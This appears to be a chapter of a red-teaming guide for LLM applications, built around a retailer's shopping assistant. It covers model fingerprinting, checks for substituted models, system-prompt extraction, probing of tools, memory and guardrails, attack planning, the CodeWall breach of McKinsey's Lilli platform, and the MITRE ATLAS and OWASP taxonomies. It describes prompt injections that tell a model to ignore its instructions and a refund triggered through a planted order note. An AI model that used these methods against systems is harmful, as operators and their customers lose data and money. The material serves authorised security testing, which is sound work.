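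An exposed agent can be more dangerous than an exposed model, because an agent can act. In February 2026, MITRE published an investigation of incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that the team mapped the incidents to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques on which adversaries rely. The obvious target for a scanner is the agent's control interface, the page or connection through which its owner instructs it and connects it to other services. Someone who finds an open control interface may be able to read the agent's passwords or tell it what to do, while someone who finds an open model server can use up computing time.

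### How to identify a model from its answers

The retailer's assistant offers no list of models, so the tester has to fingerprint it to identify its model. If the model has public weights, an attacker who has identified it can download a copy and use the weights to calculate attacks. If it is proprietary, the attacker can buy access from the supplier and practise there, where the retailer can't see the attempts.

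*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that asking a model what it is gives unreliable answers. Only a small share of the models examined could give their own name, and those usually gave the family rather than the version. Others named the wrong model. SOLAR, an open model with 10.7 billion parameters, gave its name as GPT-3, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4. The paper attributes most of these errors to training on text produced by other companies' models. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt.

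A false answer can still identify a model. Phi-3-mini answers that it is GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answers that it is Phi, so the mistake distinguishes them. LLMmap, which Pasquini and colleagues built, sends eight queries and compares the pattern of answers with patterns from known models, whether or not the answers are true.

**Choosing the queries.** A good query has to meet two conditions. First, different models should answer it differently. If $d$ measures how different two answers are, and $v$ and $v'$ are two model versions, the best query $q$ by this condition achieves

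$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\Big[d\big(\mathrm{LLM}_v(q),\,\mathrm{LLM}_{v'}(q)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs of models. Second, a single model should answer the query in much the same way wherever a company deploys it. If $s$ and $s'$ are two configurations, each with its own system prompt, randomness settings and retrieval, the best query by this condition achieves

$$\min_q\; \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\Big[d\big(s(\mathrm{LLM}_v(q)),\,s'(\mathrm{LLM}_v(q))\big)\Big]$$

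"What is the capital of France?" fails the first condition because nearly every model says Paris. "Write a poem about a parcel" probably fails the second, since the same model may write a different poem each time.

The team used a simple search instead of solving these formulas directly. They collected about 50 promising queries, some handwritten and some generated by ChatGPT, and searched for a set that worked well together. Some queries ask about the model's creator or the date of its training data. Others make a plainly harmful request, because models word their refusals differently and a system prompt rarely changes the wording much. The team also tried moral questions and sentences that mix languages. Random strings of characters were poor queries on their own but could help when combined with others.

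Some of LLMmap's queries include a prompt injection telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, so that the retailer's system prompt has less influence on the answer. Adding one to a question about the model's creator raised accuracy by 4%. Using these injections makes LLMmap partly an attack under the distinction drawn above.

A ready-made text-embedding model converts each query and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its content. A neural network then combines the eight query-answer pairs. The network learns which features matter, so nobody has to write rules about favourite phrases or the length of refusals. It has about eight million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model, and runs on an ordinary computer.

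**Training the classifier.** The team simulated applications built on 42 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemma. They varied the randomness settings and used 60 system prompts. Some applications used retrieval or asked the model to reason step by step. The team trained the classifier on 75 configurations of each model, then tested its accuracy with system prompts and templates it hadn't seen.

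In closed-set identification, LLMmap's classifier picks one of the 42 models. This works well if the target is one of them, but if it isn't, the classifier still picks one. In open-set identification, the network produces a signature of 384 numbers, and LLMmap looks for the closest match in a database. The network is trained to produce similar signatures for the same model and dissimilar ones for different models. Users can add a new model's signature to the database without retraining the network.

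| What LLMmap has to identify | Average accuracy with eight queries |
|---|---|
| One of the 42 models, closed-set | 95% |
| A model used in training, open-set | 91% |
| A model left out of training but present in the database, open-set | 81% |

The 81% figure matters most to a tester, because suppliers release new models faster than anyone will retrain the tool. If the model isn't in the database, an extra classifier can detect this with about 82% accuracy. In the closed-set test, three queries were enough for 90% accuracy, which levelled off at eight queries. Accuracy was lowest for Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, largely because LLMmap confused it with other developers' fine-tuned versions of it.

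### How far to trust a fingerprint

Those experiments used only simulated applications, and four-fifths of the configurations had neither retrieval nor step-by-step prompting. The model behind the retailer's assistant is harder to identify. If a guardrail answers every off-topic question with "I can only help with orders", all eight answers may be the same whichever model the assistant uses. The tester might need to disguise the queries as shopping questions, and would then have to train LLMmap on them.

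Fingerprinting is also harder when a company has modified a model. *Beyond QA Matching*, from September 2026, describes a test in which LLMmap had to trace 22 modified models back to their parents. LLMmap's first guess was right for five of them, and the right parent was among its first three guesses for 11. This is compatible with the 95% result because in the original experiments, LLMmap had to name the deployed model rather than its parent. But if the retailer had trained an open model on its own support conversations, an attacker would want to identify the parent.

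*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that black-box fingerprinting is less reliable than methods that inspect the weights, because outputs vary between runs. Newer methods try to get more information from each exchange. *AdaptPrint* (2026), for example, proposes adapting queries to the model's responses instead of using a fixed list.

Other researchers want to identify a model without questioning it. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) calls this passive fingerprinting, meaning that the observer sees the model's outputs but doesn't control its inputs. The term is easily confused with passive reconnaissance, which avoids probing the target altogether. One study it cites used actions in a web browser and their timing to identify which of 14 models was operating the browser. Another inferred the model family behind an automated hacking agent from the commands it typed into a honeypot. These methods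 are more useful for defense than for the retailer's tester, since the retailer could use them to identify a model that is attacking it.

A fingerprint is best used to decide which attacks to try first. If LLMmap suggests a Llama model, the tester can begin with attacks that have beaten Llama models and keep some of the budget for the rest. A wrong guess then wastes a few messages. Dropping all other attacks because of the guess would be much riskier.

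### Is it the advertised model?

Fingerprinting can also help customers check that a supplier is providing the model they are paying for. A supplier could save money by quietly substituting a cheaper model, or by quantizing the original, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then use a statistical test to check whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

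Their method starts with a simple measure of similarity. For two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, $k(y,y')$ is the number of positions at which both have the same token. If $P$ is the trusted copy and $Q$ is the service, the distance between them is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[k(y_P,y'_P)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[k(y_Q,y'_Q)\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(y_P,y_Q)\big]$$

The first two terms measure how similar each source's answers are to one another, and the last measures similarity across the two sources. If both sources run the same model with the same settings, all three averages are equal and the distance is zero, though a limited sample will rarely give exactly zero. One way to judge the result is to shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often chance alone produces a distance at least as large.

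In the main simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, or 250 answers from each source. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the test typically detected quantization or watermarking 77% of the time. (A watermark is a pattern that a supplier deliberately adds to a model's outputs, unlike a fingerprint, which comes from the model's ordinary behaviour.) The test caught every swap to a different model except some between members of the Llama family, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

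The team then checked 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta, Llama's developer, had released. The test can't identify the cause, which could be cheating by the supplier or a mistake in the settings. But some services were further from the official weights than a different model would have been, so the differences weren't all trivial.

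Resellers appear to be less reliable. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They then checked eight models on each of three popular services from this group, using LLMmap with an updated list of models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the fingerprint didn't match the advertised model. For example, two services selling GPT-5 gave answers closer to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

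Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods on six services of their own, three honest and three with a substituted model. LLMmap was right 96% of the time, while model equality testing was right 88% of the time and missed 19% of substitutions. Still, the fingerprints don't prove that all 11 cases were fraud. One service advertising GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o, and another advertising GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5. A reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to substitute a larger model, so LLMmap may have been wrong, or the resellers may have been sending requests to whatever model they had available.

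In the study, all three resellers advertising Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the model's fingerprint, although one match was weak. On a set of medical exam questions, the official service scored 84% and the resellers averaged 37%. On one jailbreak test, the official model had a harmfulness score of 0.90, where higher is worse, compared with about 0.67 for the resellers. Settings or hidden instructions might explain the gaps, but a tester who practises attacks on a resold copy may still be misled about how the official model would respond.

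Suppliers can also try to fool the test by faking a fingerprint, as *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) warns. Elzer and colleagues ran honeypots on which visitors used 172 system prompts telling the model to pretend to be a more capable one, either Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2. One possible motive is to resell access to other people's servers under the name of a better model.

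Model equality testing is hard for an outside tester to apply to the retailer's assistant, because the tester has no trusted copy with the same system prompt and help pages. The tester can still compare this month's answers with last month's. A difference might mean that the supplier has replaced the model, or only that someone has edited the returns policy. Either way, the old test results may no longer apply, so it would make sense to repeat at least some of the attacks.

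### Hiding the model

Protecting a model server is fairly easy. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) recommends that operators configure the software to accept connections only from the machine it runs on, where possible, and put any remote access behind a login or a private network. This is slightly less convenient but stops most of the activity that the honeypots recorded.

Hiding the model behind a public chatbot is much harder. Pasquini and colleagues tried a defence that scans each answer for the name of a model or its developer and for typical refusal phrases. When it finds one, it replaces the answer with either a fixed sentence or an answer from a randomly chosen model. Both versions cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, and the random model was more effective because it misled the classifier.

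The defence could affect ordinary customers, because a randomly chosen model might not clearly refuse a request for an unsafe way to clean a kettle. The retailer would also have to pay for the other models and make sure that none of them mishandled customers' data. Attackers can adapt, too. When the team replaced the detected queries with other kinds, identification accuracy returned to a level comparable with the original. Attackers could identify models with high accuracy even from random everyday requests, such as rewriting a sentence, if they sent enough of them.

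Limiting the number of messages would slow down a comparison that needs 250, but it offers little protection against a method that needs only eight. The retailer should therefore assume that a determined attacker can learn which model it uses. Keeping the model's name secret may delay an attack slightly, but a cap on refunds still works once the attacker knows the name.

### Permission

Active reconnaissance needs the owner's permission, even when the questions look harmless. Pasquini and colleagues ran LLMmap only on applications they controlled, and they warn that unauthorised fingerprinting could violate privacy policies or confidentiality agreements. Some of LLMmap's queries are harmful requests, which could trigger an alarm or get the tester's account suspended.

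The retailer's consent may not be enough, because other companies own parts of the system. The model supplier has its own terms of use, and a hosting company may restrict scanning. A scan can also find a server that looks like the retailer's but belongs to someone else. The tester should agree in writing which servers and accounts are in scope and how many messages to send, and should confirm who owns any newly found server before sending it requests.

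## Mapping instructions, tools, data and filters, and choosing the tests

Fingerprinting may suggest which model the retailer rents, but the refund tool, the order notes and the rules on returns are the retailer's own. An outside tester learns about those mainly by talking to the assistant. Some of the answers will be wrong, because a language model asked to describe itself will produce a plausible description even when it has no accurate information.

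Testers collect what they learn in a target profile, a list of claims about the system with the evidence for each.

| What to learn | Kind of probe | Useful evidence | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and rules | Ordinary questions, then requests to describe or translate the instructions | The same specific wording in separate sessions | The model invents a typical set of rules |
| Tools and their parameters | Tasks that only a tool could complete | A change in the account, or a fact the model couldn't guess | The model names a tool it doesn't have, or claims to have used one |
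| Retrieval sources | A question that only one page or note answers | An odd detail from that source | The model answers from general knowledge |
| Memory | An invented fact in one session and a question about it in the next | The fact comes back | The first session was still open |
| Guardrails | Pairs of messages that differ in one respect | The same stock reply to very different messages | The tester blames a filter for the model's own refusal |

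### Recovering the system prompt

The system prompt is an obvious place to start, since it may list the tools, the refund limit and the exceptions to the rules. Such leaks seem to belong under "hidden context exposure", a category mentioned in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) describes extracting Bing Chat's system prompt using Japanese, although the prompt prohibited discussing its instructions. The same request failed in English, probably because a filter blocked word-for-word copies. The study also recovered one prompt through several languages and got exactly the same text each time, which the paper cites as a sign that the text was real.

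Most recent extractions give a paraphrase, which is harder to check. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, built an agent that chooses among 28 hand-designed approaches, half of them single messages and half longer conversations. The agent never sees the real prompt, so it checks whether the answers agree with one another. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 3,072 numbers, and the similarity of answers $A$ and $B$ is

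$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B)=\frac{e_A\cdot e_B}{\lVert e_A\rVert\,\lVert e_B\rVert}$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the two lists. The agent compares repeats of one approach, then compares different approaches, and averages the two results into a consistency score. Zheng and colleagues counted 0.7 or more as a success.

By that rule, the agent succeeded on all 41 models tested. With a threshold of 0.85, it would have succeeded on only 46% of them. The team also rated the quality of the extractions. Only one (2%) gave the actual text, while 29% gave detailed rules and 68% gave little more than an identity and generic principles about being helpful and harmless.

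Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that consistency measures agreement rather than accuracy when there is no published prompt to compare. Two answers that both contain promises to be helpful and to refuse illegal requests will agree closely, even if neither has anything to do with a hidden prompt. The team reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and a model reached that way may have no operator's prompt to reveal. Of the 41 models, 11 named the wrong developer, and six of those never gave the right one, whichever approach the agent used.

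When extracted prompts could be compared with real ones, the results were better than these objections might suggest. The prompt extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the one its developer had published, and those from two open-source coding assistants scored 0.87 and 0.67. So extraction works on real products, but a tester can't tell from the score alone whether a particular sentence is genuine.

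A high similarity score can also hide a serious error. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, took an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise the events, and reversed it so that the agent must refuse. The two versions scored almost 97 out of 100 on BERTScore, a common measure of similarity. They therefore also count how many structural keywords, such as tool names and specific restrictions, an extraction recovers.

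They describe what an outsider sees as

$$y=f\big(\mathrm{LLM}(x\mid\theta)\big)$$

where $x$ is the tester's message, $\theta$ is the system prompt and $f$ is whatever the product does to the model's output before showing it. In a plain chatbot $f$ changes nothing. An agent may hide its reasoning and tool calls and show only the final action, which leaves less to work from. Li and colleagues found that a simple extraction attack got worse as $f$ hid more and as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000.

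ExtraHerO first recovers an outline, then asks about each part in turn. In its developers' tests on 150 chatbot prompts running on GPT-4o, it recovered an average of 31% of the keywords, compared with 20% for the best older method. On six agents that operate phones, browsers or computers, it recovered between 4% and 77%.

One of the targets was an inventory bot for a retail warehouse, which had three tools, for checking stock, reordering it and predicting demand. ExtraHerO recovered all three tools and scored 100% on keywords. But the recovered prompt also gave the bot responsibility for supplier reliability, quality control and regulatory compliance, none of which appears in the original. The keyword score measures only what an extraction found, so it doesn't penalise additions. A tester who trusted that prompt might waste time attacking compliance duties the bot was never given.

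ExtraHerO has a rule for catching some inventions. If $T_i$ is the set of distinct tokens in the reconstruction after step $i$, the share of new material is

$$IG_i=\frac{|T_i\setminus T_{i-1}|}{|T_{i-1}|}$$

The tool also keeps written notes on what is still missing. If the notes barely change while the target's answers keep adding new words, the tool treats the answers as invented and restarts with a different line of questioning. It stops when the notes barely change and few new words appear. The rule is only a heuristic, because a target that suddenly revealed several real instructions would also produce many new words.

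Telling the model to keep its prompt secret helps more than some similarity scores suggest, because it seems to protect specific details better than the general meaning. In Zheng and colleagues' controlled tests on four models, a simple instruction to do so reduced similarity to the real prompt by only 6%, and a detailed description of the attacks reduced it by 18%. Li and colleagues also found a modest fall in similarity for ExtraHerO, from 81 to 73, but the share of keywords recovered fell from 50% to 15%. The instruction may therefore keep an attacker from learning an exact refund limit, but it will do little to hide what kind of assistant the model is.

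### Telling invention from fact

Repeating a question in fresh sessions catches random inventions but can miss consistent ones. Suppose the retailer's assistant has no tool for checking gift-card balances but claims to have one in 30% of sessions. If the errors were independent, the chance of it making the claim in five sessions in a row would be $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%. But the sessions all use the same model, so the errors may not be independent. If the model has learned that shop assistants can usually check gift cards, it may claim to have the tool every time.

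As a control, testers can give a similar model a short, generic system prompt for a shop assistant and ask it the same questions. If that model describes the same "hidden rules", the real assistant's answers are probably weak evidence about the retailer's setup. Specific details that appear only in the real assistant's answers are better evidence. The retailer can also quickly check a recovered system prompt by comparing it with the original.

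Tools are easier to verify because they have effects outside the conversation. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a testing framework, AI-Infra-Guard, that has its test agent fetch a tester-controlled web page containing a known token. The framework confirms the weakness only if the token appears in the reply, since the model couldn't have guessed it. The paper's auditor for tool servers must also judge the response, never the tester's own input. Sending a request written to attack a database doesn't prove a weakness unless the reply shows one, for example by containing the database's contents.

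The framework ranks evidence by strength, treating a leaked secret or a command's output as objective and a claim to have bypassed access controls as subjective, since checking that claim requires knowing who was allowed to see what. It overrates system prompts by grouping them with other leaked secrets. An owner can check an API key by trying it, but someone has to compare a plausible set of instructions with the real ones to confirm it.

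The tester also has to verify side effects, for example by checking at the bank that a promised refund was made. Other side effects may never appear in the reply, as Zhou, Jiang and colleagues note in *GreyZone* (2026). As a negative control, the tester can ask about an order number that doesn't exist. If the assistant gives a location for the parcel, its other statements about orders need checking.

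### Listing tools, data sources and filters

The closest thing to a measured result on listing an agent's tools is *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which studied six coding assistants, including Cursor, Claude Code and Copilot. Models often refuse to reveal their instructions in conversation but are more likely to reveal them when filling in the fields of a tool request. The researchers connected their own tool with a field for the agent's internal context, and the agents often supplied their system prompts and descriptions of their other tools.

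By the team's own measure, this method recovered the most text in 18 of 25 combinations of agent and model. The team then used what it learned to tailor an attack that ran commands through all six assistants. The method requires the attacker to add a tool to the agent, which a visitor to the retailer's web chat can't do, but it would become relevant if the retailer let outside sellers connect their own tools.

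A tester who has access only to the chat must infer the assistant's tools from what it does. The tester can make an honest return of a test purchase to see whether the assistant can issue a refund, and request a refund of half the price of a chipped mug to see whether it can choose the amount. A tool that accepts any amount is more dangerous than one that can only refund the full price. Even if both requests succeed, the tester doesn't know the parameter's name, and an employee may have approved the payment.

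To test retrieval, the tester can add an odd but harmless fact to a test order's delivery note and ask about the delivery. If the answer includes the fact, the assistant reads the notes. The weather note described earlier tests whether it also follows instructions in them. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) tries to reconstruct the whole source behind a retrieval tool through conversation alone. One difficulty it identifies is that the agent may pick a different tool from the one the tester has in mind. The retailer's tester could easily mistake an answer from an order note for one from a help page.

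Some agents also store information about users between sessions. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) showed that ordinary queries could extract private records from such a memory, and *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack on systems that keep each user's memories separate. To check whether the retailer's assistant has a memory, the tester can mention an invented dog called Biscuit, start a new session and ask for the dog's name. If the assistant answers "Biscuit", that is good evidence of a memory, provided the test tool really did start a new session. "I don't know" is weaker evidence that there is no memory, because the assistant may store only facts useful for shopping.

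Guardrails are the hardest part to map, because their refusals can look just like the model's own. *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) identifies a guardrail by sending prompts crafted to affect one particular filter. The method worked on four candidate guardrails, but the study excluded rule-based filters and didn't attempt fully proprietary ones. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) instead collects many inputs and outputs and uses them to train a copy of the filter, which an attacker could practise against unobserved.

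The retailer's tester rarely needs anything so elaborate. If requests about recalls, rival shops and recipes all get the same sentence at the same speed, that sentence probably comes from a filter. Refusals that mention details of each question probably come from the model. To choose attacks, the tester may only need to record that the assistant refuses, without determining why.

### From a profile to a test plan

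A tool can build the profile and choose its attacks in the same loop:

```
profile = empty list of claims, evidence and status
goals   = harms the owner wants tested
budget  = agreed number of messages

send ordinary customer questions
record replies and effects in profile; subtract messages from budget

while budget remains and some goals are open:
    rank open goals using profile
    goal = highest-ranked open goal

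    if goal relies on an unconfirmed claim:
        probe = cheapest check of that claim
    else:
        probe = mildest untried attack on goal

    send probe in a fresh session
    record replies and effects in profile; subtract messages from budget

    if harm is confirmed:               close goal as "succeeded"
    else if a needed part seems absent: close goal as "not applicable"
    else if no attacks are left:        close goal as "no success found"

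report profile, results and goals still open
```

Several published tools work roughly this way. *An Automated Approach to Red Teaming Language Models and AI Applications*, a post by nramanan and sdrolia on Palo Alto Networks' community blog, describes a system that opens with harmless conversation, then uses the answers to set attack goals and draft the criteria for judging them. The post gives no measured results. The framework in *Securing the AI Agent* sends at most one light probe when a needed capability seems absent, tries mild attacks before strong ones, and stops after one confirmed success of each type. Stopping after one success saves money but doesn't show how often the attack works, so the tester should keep some of the budget for repeats.

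Another review titled *SoK*, on agents that attack computer networks, supports explicit stopping conditions. It found that the better reconnaissance agents kept track of what they had already seen and stopped at the right time, while long reasoning without new information tended to waste effort.

A tester asks a retailer's assistant where a test parcel is. The assistant gives the right delivery day, and its answer changes when the tester changes the day on the website, so the tester records order lookup as confirmed in the profile. The tester then asks the assistant in three new sessions what it can do. It mentions refunds every time and gift-card balances once. A legitimate return produces a real refund, which confirms the refund tool, but the gift-card tool is still only a claim. An odd detail from a delivery note appears in an answer, which confirms that the assistant reads notes.

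To rank the goals, the tester can use a simple formula:

$$\text{priority}=\frac{P(\text{needed parts exist})\times P(\text{attack works})\times \text{harm}}{\text{messages needed}}$$

The values below are invented, with harm on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Goal | Parts exist | Attack works | Harm | Messages | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See another test account's order | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.100 |
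| Get a refund after the deadline | 1.0 | 0.3 | 6 | 20 | 0.090 |
| Trigger a refund through an order note | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8 | 30 | 0.072 |
| Get a joke about a rival shop | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1 | 10 | 0.060 |
| Misuse the gift-card tool | 0.1 | 0.3 | 6 | 20 | 0.009 |

The tester starts with the other account's order and finds that the assistant asks for a postcode as well as an order number. If that lowers the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.02, the goal's priority falls to 0.020 and it drops from first place to fourth, leaving the late refund first. But the probabilities are guesses, and a retailer would be unwise to skip testing its customers' privacy because of one. The owner should set a minimum number of test messages for each serious harm, whatever its calculated priority.

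The tool also has to decide which kind of probe to send next. Zheng and colleagues give each approach $s$ the score

$$\bar r_s+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}$$

where $\bar r_s$ is its success rate so far, $n_s$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, $N$ is the total number of attempts and $c$ is $\sqrt2$. The second term favours approaches that the agent has rarely tried. After ten attempts, role-play with two successes in eight would score about 1.01, while translation with none in two would score about 1.52, so the agent would try translation again.

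In a test on Claude Sonnet 4, this rule reached a similarity of 0.867 to the real prompt within five attempts, while random choice needed ten. With only three attempts, an agent that simply asked for the prompt scored 0.801 and the rule scored 0.756, so asking directly may be the best plan when few attempts are possible.

### Does reconnaissance make attacks work better?

Few experiments compare the same attack with and without reconnaissance. The closest is by Li and colleagues, who used prompt injection to try to make a chatbot print a harmless sentence. The attack succeeded 13.3% of the time without an extracted system prompt and between 40.7% and 76.7% of the time with one, depending on which of six extraction methods they used. Prompts extracted by ExtraHerO were the most effective.

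Much of this large improvement may come from the attack's wording, which also changed. The version without reconnaissance told the model to ignore its instructions, which models often refuse to do. The second version asked for the sentence as an acknowledgement that the model had received the text that followed. One of the six methods recovered less than 1% of the real prompts' keywords, yet using its extractions still tripled the success rate. A fair test would use the second version's wording with an unrelated prompt of similar length.

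*X-AgentRed* (2026) offers indirect evidence from agents connected to many services. Across four agents, it found 192 scenarios with unintended or harmful outcomes, compared with 105 for the STAC method and 27 for the TRACE method. It also explored about three times as many tools as STAC. But TRACE explored more tools than STAC and found far fewer problems, so exploring more tools doesn't alone explain the results.

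Reconnaissance is more clearly useful for avoiding pointless tests, such as hundreds of attacks on a gift-card tool that doesn't exist. But a wrong entry in the profile can remove the test for a real weakness from the plan. Zhou and colleagues tested four automated services on 46 attack scenarios in real agent applications, and together the services succeeded in only 18. A failure may mean that the service never reached the weakness, so a profile should record "not found" separately from "absent".

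### The Lilli case

A profile built only from conversation leaves out the web application around the model. In February 2026, the security start-up CodeWall pointed an AI agent at Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey, and the agent got in without manipulating a chatbot. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which software can send the platform requests, and 22 of them required no login. One of those 22 was open to SQL injection because it handled the values in a request safely but not the field names. CodeWall says the agent could read and write the whole production database within two hours.

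McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. The two companies emphasise different aspects of the damage. CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and 728,000 files. McKinsey says its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data. Both could be right, since CodeWall was mostly counting what the flaw exposed and McKinsey was describing what anyone took. But CodeWall sells this kind of testing, and McKinsey didn't name the forensics firm.

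The Stack reported 728,000 exposed files, while the OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) refers to file names, so even the file count is unclear. CodeWall described the agent as working with no human in the loop, although CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that he had prompted a model to look for prominent organisations with public disclosure policies, and the model chose McKinsey. Price regards such a policy as permission to test, but it is a less certain basis than the written agreement recommended above.

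Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, called the flaws classic application failures that happened to reach an AI system. Their consequences were less typical. CodeWall says that the database held 95 configurations containing Lilli's system prompts and model settings, and that an attacker could have rewritten the prompts without changing any code. Extraction through chat, by contrast, might have recovered a paraphrase of one prompt.

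Price said that McKinsey's own tests had missed the flaw for more than two years, and that OWASP ZAP, a conventional scanner, missed it too. For the retailer, the profile should list every address that the chat page contacts, whether each one authenticates requests, and who can edit the system prompt. A chat-only tool can't find this information, so someone has to test for it separately.

### Noisy agents and human guidance

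CodeWall's agent needed 15 rounds of trial and error on one flaw, which is few for an autonomous tool. OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (October 2026) compares autonomous agents with human-guided use of AI against live targets. Both approaches reduced the expertise an attack needed but did not eliminate it. The autonomous agents often produced noisy, repetitive activity, while people guiding a model could be quieter. The comparison is more realistic than the project's first phase, OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation v1.0* (2025), which used a deliberately vulnerable practice site. However, it covers AI as the attacker, and the targets may not have been AI systems.

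Other evidence supports this. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, a practitioner's article from November 2026, argues that these agents succeed largely because they can make many attempts and follow-ups. Repeated tests improve a finding if the agent uses the responses to revise its guess, but not if it just repeats a mistaken assumption. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents solved nine of ten challenges that had a clear end point, but had trouble telling what mattered from what only looked interesting.

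Capable agents can still produce false positives. HackerOne, which sells security testing, describes a Stanford study on a university network of about 8,000 machines, in which the best AI agent beat nine of ten human testers. That agent's false positive rate was 18%, the lowest of any AI agent in the study.

A noisy agent could spoil its own profile of the retailer's assistant. If the shop blocks the test account after 300 strange messages, every later refusal comes from the block, but the testing tool may record the assistant as well defended. A noisy run is useful if the retailer wants to know whether its alarms work. Otherwise, it makes sense for a person to choose the goals and read the early replies, then leave the repeats to the agent. That person could notice that the gift-card tool doesn't exist before the agent sends 200 messages attacking it.

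## What MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists contain

The retailer's test plan describes its goals, such as triggering a refund through an order note, in the retailer's own terms. Comparing that plan with another company's, or with a vendor's list of probes, requires a shared vocabulary, which testers often take from MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists. ATLAS lists what adversaries do, while the OWASP lists cover what goes wrong in an application.

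If a thief gets a refund through an order note, ATLAS breaks the theft into steps. The thief works out that the assistant reads order notes (Gather RAG-Indexed Targets), types an instruction into the delivery box (Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application), and waits for the model to follow it (LLM Prompt Injection, in its indirect form). The assistant runs the refund tool (AI Agent Tool Invocation), and the retailer loses money (Financial Harm). OWASP lists the two weaknesses that made the theft possible. The model obeyed text it should have treated only as data (Prompt Injection). The assistant could also issue refunds without anyone's approval (Excessive Agency), a weakness that exists even if nobody exploits it.

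The division has exceptions. ATLAS's Financial Harm is a result rather than something an adversary does, and OWASP's top entry, prompt injection, shares its name with an attack. ATLAS and OWASP also define prompt injection differently. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's definition includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. If a customer pastes in a courier's email that ends "please reply in German", and the assistant switches to German, that could count as prompt injection under OWASP's definition but not under ATLAS's, which requires an adversary.

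### Tactics, techniques and platforms

MITRE's 2026.07 data file lists 16 tactics, which contain 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, or narrower versions of techniques. For example, LLM Prompt Injection has direct, indirect and triggered sub-techniques. In a triggered injection, a user action or an event in the victim's system activates the planted text.

Fourteen of the 16 tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI. The table groups the tactics into rough stages, which are not part of ATLAS.

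| Stage | Tactics | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Reconnaissance, Resource Development, AI Attack Staging | Practising on a similar model |
| Getting in | Initial Access, AI Model Access | Opening the web chat |
| Working inside | Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement | Planting an instruction that the assistant remembers in later chats |
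| Using the access | Collection, Command and Control, Exfiltration, Impact | Copying out customers' addresses |

One technique can serve several tactics. According to MITRE, an adversary may use LLM Jailbreak for Defense Evasion, to get past the model's rules and obtain information or harmful text, or for Privilege Escalation, to make the model run tools for the adversary's purposes. Persuading the retailer's assistant to reveal its instructions would be Defense Evasion, and persuading it to use a staff-only refund tool would be Privilege Escalation. The jailbreak's wording could be identical in both cases, so a tester has to know the attacker's aim to pick the tactic.

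Jailbreaks fit the name of the Defense Evasion tactic better than its definition. MITRE defines the tactic as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, such as malware detectors. A jailbreak usually gets around a refusal, and the retailer may have a complete log of it.

Each technique also has a platform field, which shows the kinds of system it applies to. The four values are Predictive AI (such as the classifier that sorts photographs of returned goods), Generative AI, Agentic AI and Enterprise, which covers ordinary company systems. Many techniques have more than one value. Of the 101 techniques, 65 are marked for generative or agentic AI, the categories relevant to the retailer's assistant, and 12 of those apply only to agents. Another 32, including phishing and the use of stolen accounts, are marked only as Enterprise.

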